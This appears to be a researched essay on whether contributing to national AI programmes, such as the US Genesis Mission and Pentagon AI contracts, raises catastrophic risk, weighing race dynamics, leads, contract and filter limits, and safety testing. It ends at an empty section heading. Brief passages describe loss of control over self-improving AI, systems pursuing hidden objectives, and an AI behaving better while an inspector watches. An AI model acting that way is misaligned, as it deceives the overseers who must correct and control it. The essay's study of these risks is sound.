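# Contributing to a national government's AI programme: when helping raises catastrophic risk

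## What counts as helping a government with AI, and what a safety cost is

Governments that want advanced AI rarely build it alone. They hire researchers, buy or borrow models and computing power from companies, ask outsiders for advice, and use what scientists and firms have published. People who study AI governance, meaning how societies can steer the technology, disagree about when such help is dangerous. They worry that a well-meant contribution to one state's programme can raise the chance of a catastrophe for everyone, for instance by speeding up a race between states or deploying a system before anyone can control it.

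In October 2026 the US Department of Energy, which runs the country's 17 national laboratories, opened a fellowship for graduate students. *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Graduate Fellowship to Advance American Scientific Leadership* (2026) describes training and research at those laboratories and with industry partners. Suppose a doctoral student in materials science who works with machine learning wins a place. The work is legal, and she would defend its purpose (better battery materials, say) to anybody. She also thinks that competition between states over AI could end very badly. Would her two years in the laboratory make that more likely? If she turned the place down, would anything change except who does the work? To answer, she needs to know what sort of programme she would be joining, how her work would contribute to it, and what would happen if she stayed away.

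### Four kinds of programme

A government AI programme is any effort that a state runs, funds or takes a stake in to build, acquire or use advanced AI. It may do civilian science, serve the military and intelligence agencies, test AI for safety, or try to build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds humans at almost all cognitive tasks. The first three kinds exist, but a state-led superintelligence project has so far only been proposed.

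The Genesis Mission, the programme behind the student's fellowship, is the US government's flagship in civilian science. President Trump created it on 24 November 2025 by executive order (a directive to federal agencies), published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). The order directs the Department of Energy to combine supercomputers, cloud computing and federal scientific datasets into a single platform. Researchers are meant to use it to train scientific foundation models (large models that others then adapt to particular fields) and to create AI agents that test hypotheses and automate laboratory work. The aim is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade.

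Outside organisations signed up quickly. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) lists 24 that had signed memorandums of understanding by 18 December 2025, including the AI developers Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, the chipmakers NVIDIA, AMD and Intel, and Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies and intelligence agencies. Such a memorandum records an intention to work together. Some signatories already had projects with the department, while others had only answered a request for information, so the signatures alone show little about how much anyone contributed.

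The pledges of July 2026 are firmer evidence. The Department of Energy (2026) announced that partners had committed more than $800 million in computing resources and credits, access to AI models, cloud infrastructure, expertise, research partnerships and direct funding. It gave no breakdown, and credits on a company's own cloud are not cash. For scale, Washenko (2026), in *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI*, put the whole mission at $5 billion. In October officials added 12 larger awards worth $159 million and counted 297 projects in the first year (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). One team will build a digital twin of a fusion device, a simulation precise enough to plan the device's operation, and another will map underground reservoirs for geothermal energy.

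All this is civilian work, but it isn't clearly separate from national security work. President Trump listed stronger national security among the mission's purposes. The mission's partner consortium includes five plants and sites of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that maintains American nuclear weapons. Because the order calls for one shared platform, a student who writes a better simulation tool for batteries can't assume that only battery researchers will use it.

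China has a rough civilian counterpart in its AI Plus plan, which the State Council, the country's cabinet, issued in August 2025 to spread AI through research, industry and public services. On the military side, Reuters reported in October 2025 that Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, had unveiled a combat-support vehicle that ran on a model from DeepSeek, a private Chinese AI company. In the United States, the main military buyer is the Pentagon (the Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since 2025), which signed agreements with AI firms in 2026.

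Britain has the best-known programme for safety testing. Its government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute's staff test advanced models, some of them before release, for dangerous abilities such as help with cyber-attacks or biological weapons, and look for ways around the models' safeguards. Someone who wants to do only safety work may also end up working for an intelligence agency. President Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the National Security Agency, the Pentagon's electronic intelligence service, part of the responsibility for "Secure Frontier Model Deployment".

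### The kind that is only a proposal

In 2024, a US congressional commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people across most mental work. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) treats such a project, with development centralised under direct government control, as worth preparing for, and notes that experts disagree about how likely it is. It also warns that without enough caution and security, a centralised project could do more damage to national security than the status quo.

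Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* proposes three criteria for such a project: the US government starts it, it pools the private sector's AI resources, such as computing power, and its spending on computing reaches a share of national income similar to that of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo moon programme at their peaks. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, puts the cost of each project at about 0.4 per cent of US output a year, or roughly $100 billion today.

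The Genesis Mission does not fit these criteria. The government started it, but the partners lend resources and keep control of the rest, and $5 billion is a twentieth of what one year on the Manhattan Project's scale would cost. President Trump's order nevertheless describes the effort as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The Hamiltonian Journal, published by the Alexander Hamilton Society, an American foreign-policy group, takes the launch as a sign that the administration sees a race for AGI. Yet it concludes that the mission is designed as a scientific platform for government laboratories and has no mechanism for the industrial coordination needed to scale up AI across firms. That seems right as a description of the programme today, but the same platform, staff and partnerships might serve a different purpose in five years.

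American official vocabulary has since become a poor guide to what kind of AI work a job involves. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) explains that the order keeps the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that humans set, including a program that forecasts hospital admissions. A researcher who reads "Super Intelligence" in an American job advertisement can therefore conclude only that the job involves AI. The "Super Intelligence Force" that the president announced in October also appears, from Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), to be a task force for coordinating federal policy,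 and its announced duties do not include building anything.

### Building, supplying, advising, publishing

A contribution is anything that helps a programme: labour, models, computing power, money, research results or advice. Contributions differ in how directly they help.

The people who build are the most closely involved in the programme. The student would be one of them, as are the teams with Genesis awards. They see some of what the programme does with their work, and they can object or leave.

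Suppliers provide what the builders use. A company that grants access to its model or donates computing time doesn't have to enter the laboratory, and often cannot see what happens there. As long as the model runs on the company's own machines, it can still set terms or cut off access. A company that has handed over the model or sold the chips has mostly given up that control.

Advisers influence decisions about a product without building it. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes working groups on model development and validation, data standards, computing and robotics. An adviser to one of these groups might write no code but still affect which checks a model has to pass before anyone relies on it.

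People who publish their work are the furthest removed from a government's programme. President Trump's order directs the department to give the Genesis platform access to open scientific datasets, and to plan for bringing in data from federally funded research. A biologist who posted her protein measurements online in 2019 may therefore end up helping a programme that didn't exist then. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so an arms maker can download a model and run it without asking. This kind of help is an indirect contribution, because it reaches a programme through other people's choices.

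A contributor's distance from the programme is a fairly good guide to how much control they keep, but a much weaker guide to how much their contribution matters. One openly released model could help a military programme more than a hundred fellows could, and its developer could not take it back.

### Safety cost

The safety cost of a contribution is the rise in the chance of catastrophe that it causes, compared with what would have happened without it. Catastrophe here means harm on the scale of a great-power war, a lasting seizure of power, mass death, or loss of control over AI. For the student:

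safety cost = P(catastrophe if she takes the place) − P(catastrophe if she does not)

Her safety cost is how much higher the chance of catastrophe is if she takes the fellowship than if she doesn't, though people often mistakenly compare the risk before and after the fellowship. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance rises from 5 to 6 per cent while she is at the laboratory. If an equally good applicant would have taken her place and done the same work, it would have risen to 6 per cent anyway, so her safety cost is close to zero rather than one percentage point. The comparison also depends on what she would have done instead. If she would have joined a company that was rushing out a more dangerous system, taking the fellowship might lower the risk, which would make her safety cost negative. Good safety testing should also have a negative safety cost if its results lead someone to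 fix a flaw that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

One person's contribution will nearly always change the risk of catastrophe by a tiny amount, but that amount can still matter. If a contribution added one chance in ten million of a catastrophe that killed all eight billion people alive, the expected toll would be 800 deaths. A contribution that lowered the risk by the same amount would save 800 lives in expectation. Nobody can measure probabilities this small, so in practice the argument is about how the work could raise or lower the risk, and roughly by how much.

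People often raise two other objections to government work alongside this one, and they need different answers. The first is that a use is wrong in itself. Someone asked to help a police force track a religious minority would be right to refuse even if the tracking did not change the risk of catastrophe. The second is that a use is illegal, as when a firm ships chips abroad in breach of export controls. That is for courts to decide, whatever the effect on risk.

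The separation matters most where work passes both of those tests. One of the Genesis awards went to a team under Fermilab, a national laboratory for particle physics, that will use AI to quickly design rugged microchips for space and other high-radiation environments. The work is lawful and hard to object to. But if the method also sped up the design of chips used to train AI, it could accelerate AI development everywhere. Nothing yet shows that the method would carry over to those chips, so this is only a possibility to check. A contract that restricts a government to lawful uses would not prevent it.

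Not every cost is a safety cost. In *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Zhang (2026) notes reports that the department was diverting research money to the mission, which Darío Gil, the mission's director, disputes. If the reports are right, other scientists have a real grievance, but it is about budgets rather than safety.

### Race dynamics, lead and loss of control

Much of the disagreement about safety costs runs through three ideas.

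Race dynamics occur when each competitor's fear of falling behind leads all of them to go faster and take fewer precautions, even if none of them wants the danger. A laboratory director who would prefer to spend six more months on testing may skip it because she expects a rival to do the same, and the rival reasons the same way about her. American officials talk as if they are in such a contest. The government site *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* carries the line "We intend to win it." Such slogans are evidence of how officials think, but only weak evidence of how rivals will respond.

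A lead is the time by which one state's AI is ahead of its nearest rival's. If China could match today's best American system in eight months, the American lead is eight months. Measuring the lead in time makes clear that a state could use part of it, for example by pausing for two of those months to test a system, and still finish ahead. A contribution can lengthen a lead, shorten it, or leave it unchanged by advancing both sides equally, as published research may well do.

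Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop a powerful AI system. It differs from misuse, where a person directs the system to do harm, and from an ordinary malfunction, where someone can still switch the system off. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, quoted by Giella, finds it hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that keeps redesigning itself to be more capable, without limits. This is one executive's judgement, and it concerns systems well beyond anything the student would work on at a battery laboratory. If he is right, though, a country gets little protection from being the one that builds such a system, because a system it cannot stop endangers it however far behind its rivals are.

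## The case for helping one's government stay ahead

Leopold Aschenbrenner and Dario Amodei both believe that people could lose control of very powerful AI, and that AI experts should help the American government. Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at OpenAI, set out his view in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has published several essays on the subject since 2024. His company has sold AI to the Pentagon, so he has a commercial interest in the conclusion. Neither man denies that helping carries risks. They think the right kind of help still lowers the overall risk, because catastrophe is more likely if their government falls behind or goes ahead without people who understand the technology.

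They and their allies rely on four arguments, and someone who rejects one can still accept the others.

### Someone will build it, so an accountable state should lead

This argument depends on three premises: somebody will build superintelligence whatever any one country decides, whoever has it first will be able to dominate everybody else, and a government that answers to voters and courts would use that power better than a dictatorship would.

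In *The Free World Must Prevail*, one of the *Situational Awareness* essays, Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to support the premise about dominance. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, yet an American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people, and Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, because a vast automated workforce of scientists might develop decades' worth of military technology in a few years. He doubts that even nuclear weapons would protect the side that is behind, since better sensors could find the submarines that carry them.

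He takes China seriously as a contender. Its firms can make adequate chips, in a decade it added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total, and its spies can steal the algorithms it lacks. He cares who wins because he wants a world that can still correct its mistakes, not because he thinks American values are better. This matters to him because, he writes, he doesn't know what the right values are. A dictator with a robotic army and police force wouldn't have to fear a coup or uprising, so his mistakes could become permanent.

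Amodei has developed his position over three essays. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), as quoted in *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, he wanted a coalition of democracies to combine military superiority ("the stick") with an offer to share the benefits of AI ("the carrot"). In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he wrote that democracies should arm themselves with AI "carefully and within limits", because their own governments might abuse it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. His proposed coalition in that essay would share chips among its members, deny them to adversaries, and require members to reject AI-powered repression. He hopes the whole world will eventually join.

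American officials tend to say that their country should stay ahead in AI without explaining why. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, put "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance" at the top of his January 2026 memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. Mark Beall (2025), a former Pentagon AI official, came closer to a full argument in his testimony to Congress. He warned that superintelligent systems "in the wrong hands or without guardrails" could destroy electrical grids and create incurable viruses, but he still wanted America to dominate, partly through deregulation and acceleration. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the strategy to three ideas that spread among policymakers after the release of ChatGPT: AGI is close, it will arrive suddenly, and whoever gets there first will dominate for good.

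Amodei and Aschenbrenner both doubt that an agreement with China not to build superintelligence would hold, however dangerous the technology is. Amodei argues that nobody has a meaningful way to enforce one, so if the democracies stopped, the autocracies would carry on. Aschenbrenner argues that the reward for cheating would be too large. When the United States and the Soviet Union cut their arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of warheads, so secretly adding a few more would have gained either side very little. With AI, he thinks, a few months of secret work could win everything, and each side would know it.

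That reply depends on the premise about dominance. If a head start of a few months would not decide a war, a country gains less by cheating, and an agreement becomes easier to keep. There is some reason to doubt the premise. *Situational Awareness: A Two Year Scorecard*, a 2026 review of Aschenbrenner's forecasts, grades three of his major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, and four as open or too early to judge. The wrong one is his forecast that openly released models would fade in importance, trailing the best systems by a couple of years. The closer open models stay to the best systems, the less a country gains from having the best model, although it still needs enough computing power to run its models on a large scale.

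### A lead buys time for safety

Aschenbrenner expects an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems take over AI research and improve very quickly. He thinks developers may need to stop for six months during it to check that their systems are safe, or move much of their computing power to alignment research, which aims to make AI do what people intend. A state with a two-year lead could do either and stay ahead, but one with a two-month lead has "no margin at all for safety", and he expects it to keep racing.

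This argument requires a lead big enough to spend, and leaders who will actually spend it on safety.

The blogger Scott Alexander roughly estimated in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025) that America had ten times China's computing power, which he equated to a lead of one to two years. He put the cost of the safety laws then under discussion, plus the next round he expected, at 1 or 2 per cent of the cost of training a model. That would cut America's advantage from 10 times to about 9.8 times, while selling China advanced chips could cut it to about twice. These estimates are a year old, and Alexander based the cost of the safety laws partly on what people at AI companies told him. But the two effects differ so much that he could be wrong by a factor of ten and still be right that chip sales matter more.

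Amodei also thinks the time should come mainly from slowing the rival. He wants to deny China chips and chipmaking machines, which would give democracies a "buffer" of a few years to build more carefully. Aschenbrenner's most urgent demand is that American laboratories protect their secrets. The argument therefore supports some contributions much better than others. An engineer who stops spies from copying a model's weights lengthens the lead without hastening the arrival of dangerous systems. Finding a way to train models twice as fast does hasten their arrival, and if the method leaks, it doesn't lengthen the lead either.

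It is harder to say whether leaders would use their lead to improve safety. In *Winning Arms Races*, the writer Gwern asks what the winner would do with a year of supremacy once China had declared a national emergency and started its own crash programme. He wonders whether the winner would sabotage Chinese laboratories by hacking, ask the United Nations to ban rival systems and approve air strikes, share the technology, or just enjoy the economic growth until China caught up. Gwern suspects that people who talk about winning have no plan.

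Aschenbrenner proposes that once it's clear the United States will win decisively, it should offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in exchange for safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. He expects China to accept because it will know it has lost. But he also writes that the incentives for a first strike will be "tremendous", since a state about to lose might attack its rival's computing clusters while it still can. The Chinese leadership would have to receive the offer and believe it before anyone in Beijing decided to attack.

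There is also little sign that the Pentagon sees its lead as something to spend. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes the January memorandum as calling military AI a race "for the foreseeable future, and therefore speed wins". An official who believes that will never think the moment to slow down has come. Aschenbrenner and Amodei describe what a state with a lead could do, and a contributor needs some evidence that this state would do it. (Formal models of races, which put numbers on the trade-off, also have to assume something about how the leader behaves.)

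### Elected governments should decide how a nation defends itself

Some people would help even if their government's lead did not improve safety, because they think elected governments should make decisions about weapons. In *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicts that some form of government AGI project will exist by 2027 or 2028, probably through arrangements like those the Pentagon has with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He regards superintelligence as a weapon, at least at first, and asks readers to imagine Elon Musk in final command of the nuclear arsenal. He thinks that a chief executive with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, and that the boards and structures AI companies set up to restrain themselves failed their first test.

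Amodei accepts the principle. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (February 2026), he wrote that the Pentagon makes military decisions and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He also refused there to supply AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which led to a public dispute with the Pentagon. These positions are consistent because a government's right to decide how it fights doesn't entitle it to any particular firm's work. Amodei grants that the Pentagon may pick another supplier. Democratic authority is a good reason for contributors not to pursue their own foreign policy from inside a programme, but a much weaker reason to join one.

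Elected governments can abuse power too. Aschenbrenner replies that the American military could already seize the country, but that courts, laws and habits that have lasted for centuries prevent it, including generals' refusal to obey illegal orders. As a further check, he would have the Senate confirm the project's senior officials, since Congress and even the vice-president knew nothing of the Manhattan Project.

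But this reply depends on people who can refuse orders. Aschenbrenner himself warns that a dictator's robots would obey perfectly, and an elected president's robots might do the same. Amodei takes this more seriously. His main fear about autonomous weapons is that there will be too few "fingers on the button", so a handful of people could command a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He therefore wants a court or legal panel to be able to switch such weapons off, a ban on their use inside the country, and an end to bulk purchases of Americans' data for surveillance. None of these proposals was law when he published them in June 2026. A contributor who relies on democratic checks should find out which ones cover the system she is working on.

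### The government will use AI anyway, and use it worse

The Pentagon is adopting AI without waiting for reluctant experts. It launched its own AI platform, GenAI.mil, in December 2025. Hegseth's strategy also sets up a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement that slows AI down, unless Congress has written it into law. He is also recruiting, and Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes his hope that a new team with private-sector experience will act as "a magnet for other talented members of the tech community". The argument for helping is that if the department is going to buy and deploy these systems regardless, the country is safer when some of the people involved know how the systems fail.

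Aschenbrenner makes the same point about a superintelligence project, which he considers inevitable, though he doesn't assume it will be any good. His example is the slow start of the atomic bomb programme. After Einstein's warning in 1939, American officials took months to give the physicist Enrico Fermi $6,000 for his research. In 1941 they spent months ignoring a British report that a bomb was coming. The physicist Leo Szilard thought official short-sightedness had delayed the project by at least a year.

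But better expertise there would have produced an earlier bomb. The story shows that governments without good advice are slow, and slowness isn't obviously a danger here. The argument works only if experts make a programme more careful, not just more effective, and they can do that only if someone listens to them. Amodei offered to work with the Pentagon on making autonomous weapons more reliable, but it had not accepted by February 2026.

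Aschenbrenner admits he isn't confident that a government project would handle the dangers well, but he thinks leaving superintelligence to start-ups is closer to "praying for the best". He also argues that the government should go in early, because it takes a couple of years to secure the laboratories and bring key officials up to speed, and a government that steps in halfway through an intelligence explosion will have no time for either. This argument supports an early start for safety testers and advisers whose findings can delay a deployment. It gives much less support to the doctoral student running battery simulations, because nobody at the laboratory will ask her whether a system is ready.

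### The same argument in Beijing

People outside democracies can also use a version of the argument from accountable leadership. A researcher in London or Seoul can adopt the whole argument, either for her own country's programme or for the American-led coalition. A researcher in Shanghai can't say that voters are able to remove her government, but she can still make a case for helping it if she believes that somebody will build superintelligence, that the winner will dominate the rest, and that American domination would be worse for her country than the alternative.

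She can find support for this in the American essays. Aschenbrenner writes that those who have superintelligence will wield "complete dominance over those who don't". He would offer China non-interference, but Amodei, in January 2026, wanted democracies to use AI to help their intelligence services "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". Chinese scholars read this material. The day after Amodei published his June essay, the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two of its models. Four days after the essay appeared, Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) discussed it together with the order.

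The Chinese government has argued for its own lead in AI since well before any of these essays appeared. In its 2017 development plan for AI, the State Council called the technology a new focus of international competition. It said China had to seize the strategic initiative, in part to protect its national security, and its argument did not rely on accountability to voters.

Chinese leaders may still differ from Aschenbrenner on what the race is about. Alexander, relying mostly on private conversations, thinks that they don't really believe in superintelligence, though he considers Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, a notable exception. He describes their strategy as staying a year or two behind in models while putting AI into factories, robots and drones faster than America does. He also reports that China has its own debate about whether it can prioritise safety without losing to the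 United States. If so, cautious people in both countries face the same objection from their colleagues, that prioritising safety could mean losing to the other country, and each country's efforts to get ahead make that objection more persuasive in the other.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that America is four years from superintelligence and China five. Experts in both countries accept the argument, join their governments' programmes and double the pace of work. America now needs two years and China two and a half, so the American lead has shrunk from twelve months to six, and both countries have half as long to learn how to control what they are building. Each expert may still have reasoned correctly about what would happen if she alone stayed away.

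*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* criticises Amodei for leaving out this kind of spiral, which international relations scholars call the security dilemma: steps that one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe, and they respond. Tegmark goes further in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, arguing that the coalition strategy is against America's own security interests, whatever one thinks of China. Amodei and Aschenbrenner can fairly answer that the two governments are not alike and that it matters a great deal which of them leads. But even if they are right about China, the researcher in Shanghai will decide whether to help based on what she believes about America.

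## The case for helping only on conditions, or only with safety

Many people who accept some of these arguments still won't give a government everything it asks for. Some supply AI but limit what the government may do with it. Others will help only with making AI safer, not more powerful.

In a February 2026 statement, Anthropic refused to support mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, but listed what its model Claude already did for the Pentagon and other security agencies, including intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. The two refusals are red lines, meaning uses that a contributor won't accept on any terms. The Pentagon wants its contracts to allow "any lawful use", which would prevent the supplier from adding restrictions beyond the law. A supplier that insists on a red line can write it into the contract, enforce it through the technology,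 or put its own staff inside the programme to watch for breaches.

### Limits written into a contract

A contractual limit is a promise by the customer. If the customer breaks it, the supplier can protest, claim compensation or end the deal. These responses prevent harm only if the promise is clear, the supplier finds out about the breach, and the remedy comes in time.

In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, the procurement-law scholar Tillipman (2026) doubts that such promises are clear enough or that the remedies are quick enough. Under one clause in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance". If an analyst searches foreign messages and the system also assembles a profile of an American, the Pentagon could reply that nobody intended it. The government interprets the clause first, and often nobody else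 does before the system is used. Under an ordinary federal contract, a supplier that disagrees usually has to keep working while it pursues a claim, which may bring it money months or years later.

Finding out whether conditions are being met is harder still when the work is secret. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California records as undisputed that Anthropic couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used Claude or enforce its usage policy there by technical means. The government version of Claude gave each request a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) quotes a source who said "the whole game" was safe deployment with oversight of how the customer then used the system.

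Microsoft has enforced a limit against a state, and the case shows how much enforcement can depend on luck. In May 2025 the company announced that it had found no evidence of Israel's defence ministry breaking its terms of service (Microsoft, 2025). It admitted that it couldn't see what customers did on their own servers, or what the ministry did on a government cloud that other companies supplied. In August the Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls, collected through mass surveillance. Microsoft hired a law firm, which reviewed the company's own business records but not the ministry's files. The records supported parts of the story, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands, and Microsoft switched the services off in September. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, the company's president,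 Smith (2025), thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft couldn't get without breaking its privacy commitments to customers.

So the limit worked, but only after journalists had done the monitoring. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* adds that, according to press reports, the ministry planned to move the data to a competitor's cloud. Ending Microsoft's part in the surveillance could matter a great deal to its employees' consciences, but it may not have reduced the surveillance.

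### Limits built into the technology

A supplier can also try to make a forbidden use difficult or impossible. It can train the model to refuse certain requests, run separate filters that block them, or keep the model on machines that the supplier controls and can disconnect.

OpenAI says it does all of these. Its agreement keeps the models in the cloud, behind filters that the company runs and updates, and rules out installing them on edge devices, such as a computer aboard a drone. OpenAI reasons that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board. That is plausible for a drone that has to keep fighting after its radio link fails, but a model in a data centre can still list targets for people to approve. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that Claude was proposing targets in the American campaign in Iran.

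Tillipman thinks this kind of control may be the most meaningful protection in OpenAI's deal, because a filter can stop a use before it happens. Its value depends largely on who can change the filter. According to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, while Google reportedly agreed to adjust its safety settings when the government asks. Fortune (2026) reported that Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who said he had spent two months trying to prevent Google's deal, complained that the company couldn't veto any use. A filter that the government can have loosened will catch a careless analyst, but it won't stop a use the government has decided on.

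Refusals trained into a model go wherever the model goes, including onto networks the supplier can't see. Their weakness is that the model handles requests one at a time, and a request to translate a phone call doesn't show whether that call is the only one or one of a million.

A technical limit that works will sooner or later block something a government wants. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, notes that restrictions in Claude had more than once stopped tasks that government users requested. The court backed the Pentagon's decision to exclude Anthropic, which had won a parallel case a month earlier. Hegseth had already told the Pentagon in a January memorandum to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and Tillipman reads this as covering filters and refusals as well as contract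 terms. The Pentagon has also cleared eight firms to work on its classified networks, which, as Fudan University points out, makes it harder for any one of them to insist on its own rules.

### The contributor's own staff

OpenAI's agreement also places security-cleared engineers inside the programme and keeps cleared safety researchers "in the loop". These people can notice things that no filter would catch, such as a tool built for logistics being used in a targeting cell. They can also explain to an officer why the system isn't ready for a task.

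It is less clear what they can do about it. The government grants their security clearances and can withdraw them. They also can't describe secret work to colleagues who lack clearance, and those colleagues may be the ones deciding whether to end the contract. Tillipman quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, telling his staff, "You do not get to make operational decisions."

Staff may also side with the customer. Arab News, citing the Guardian, described concerns that Israeli employees of Microsoft had hidden details of the military work from senior managers. Nobody has established this publicly, but Microsoft has since promised to look more closely at how it manages employees' security clearances in certain countries. An engineer who wants to serve as a safeguard should settle beforehand whom she may tell and what that person can do with the information.

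Even limits that work perfectly address only some of the risks that helping creates. A ban on domestic surveillance makes it harder for a government to seize lasting power over its own people, and a ban on autonomous weapons removes one way for a war to start by accident. But neither ban slows the race between states. If a supplier's model alarms a rival's leaders into speeding up their own programme, it does so whether or not the contract contains these limits.

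### Contributing only safety work

A contributor who worries about that may prefer not to help build capabilities and to offer only testing, security, or research on reliability and alignment. She might become a tester at Britain's AI Security Institute, for example.

In early 2026 AE Studio, a software company, posted on an online forum inviting alignment researchers to do such work for the American military. Its project, AICRAFT, had money from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. It offered six researchers a professional engineering team for two weeks each, to test risky ideas that might otherwise go untried. Each researcher would work about four hours in total and receive $1,000, and the most promising project might get another three months. The organisers argued that the military can't field a system that pursues hidden objectives or behaves unpredictably in new conditions,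 so its needs could bring alignment research far more money than charities can.

One reader, who strongly opposed war, objected that militaries are the worst possible customers because they want AI that is dangerous by design. On this view, aligning a system with an army's wishes makes it better at doing harm, and researchers should give AI firm moral principles, such as a commitment to peace and lawful behaviour. Defenders of the project replied that the call for moral principles was a wish rather than a technical proposal. They also said that the money was for fundamental science, and that the Pentagon would build AI even if alignment researchers stayed away, but with worse results.

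The point about fundamental science is weak. The organisers themselves had presented military deployment as the reason for the Pentagon to pay, so the point does little to reassure a critic who fears deployment. The point that the Pentagon will build AI anyway is more serious, but it doesn't settle whether better alignment would make the Pentagon's AI safer or just more widely used. Another reader asked who would own the results and what conditions they would have to meet before publication. The answers matter because publishing a method for catching deceptive AI could make every country's programme safer, not just its owner's.

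### Who decides what is safe enough

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that safety work has already done damage. They say AI companies and safety organisations have taken terms from older engineering fields and dropped their strict meanings, which has made it easier for militaries to adopt AI that would fail the older standards.

Those standards owe much to Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later pioneered risk analysis. Starr separated measuring a risk from accepting it: engineers estimate how likely a system is to kill people, and the public, through legislators and regulators, decides how much of that risk to tolerate. That decision sets a threshold above which somebody has to act. Starr worked during a nuclear arms race and supported the bombing of Japan, yet he held that in a democracy the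 technologist's role ends with measuring the risk.

Engineers can then turn the threshold into a number. Safety integrity levels grade safeguards by how often they fail when needed. A level 1 safeguard fails between one time in ten and one in a hundred, and a level 4 safeguard fails no more than one time in 10,000. In a hypothetical plant that would have one serious accident a year without protection, a safeguard that fails one time in ten would cut that to one a decade, and one that fails one time in 10,000 would cut it to one every 10,000 years. To win approval, the builders write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system meets the threshold for a particular use in a particular setting. Aviation regulators similarly certify each aircraft design separately and have no general test for vehicles.

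Khlaaf and Myers West find that AI companies have muddled these steps. Google DeepMind's safety framework describes setting a target on the basis of a safety case, when a safety case is supposed to show that a system meets a target already set. Other commitments are that models will not "cause large-scale catastrophe", but they don't define such a catastrophe or give an acceptable probability. An officer who sees the words "safety case" may assume the old meaning and approve a system that has only "a veneer of safety". Khlaaf and Myers West also criticise Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group meant to work out how to evaluate these models, for measuring general capabilities instead of fitness for specific military tasks. They see a similar approach at Britain's AI Security Institute, so their criticism can apply to government testers too.

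They make a good case that the words have changed meaning. Their evidence that the new meanings led anyone to approve a dangerous military system is weaker, since Task Force Lima's choice of method doesn't show that safety researchers were responsible for it. Hegseth's memorandum says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". That effectively lowers the threshold, and it supports their warning that talk of a race would erode standards. But a politician lowered it in plain words, without needing a safety researcher's endorsement.

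Alignment researchers can also answer that the older methods don't cover everything they worry about. Unlike a pressure valve, an AI system might behave better because an inspector is watching, and then a failure rate measured in tests would be weak evidence of how it behaves in the field.

### Reliable enough to use

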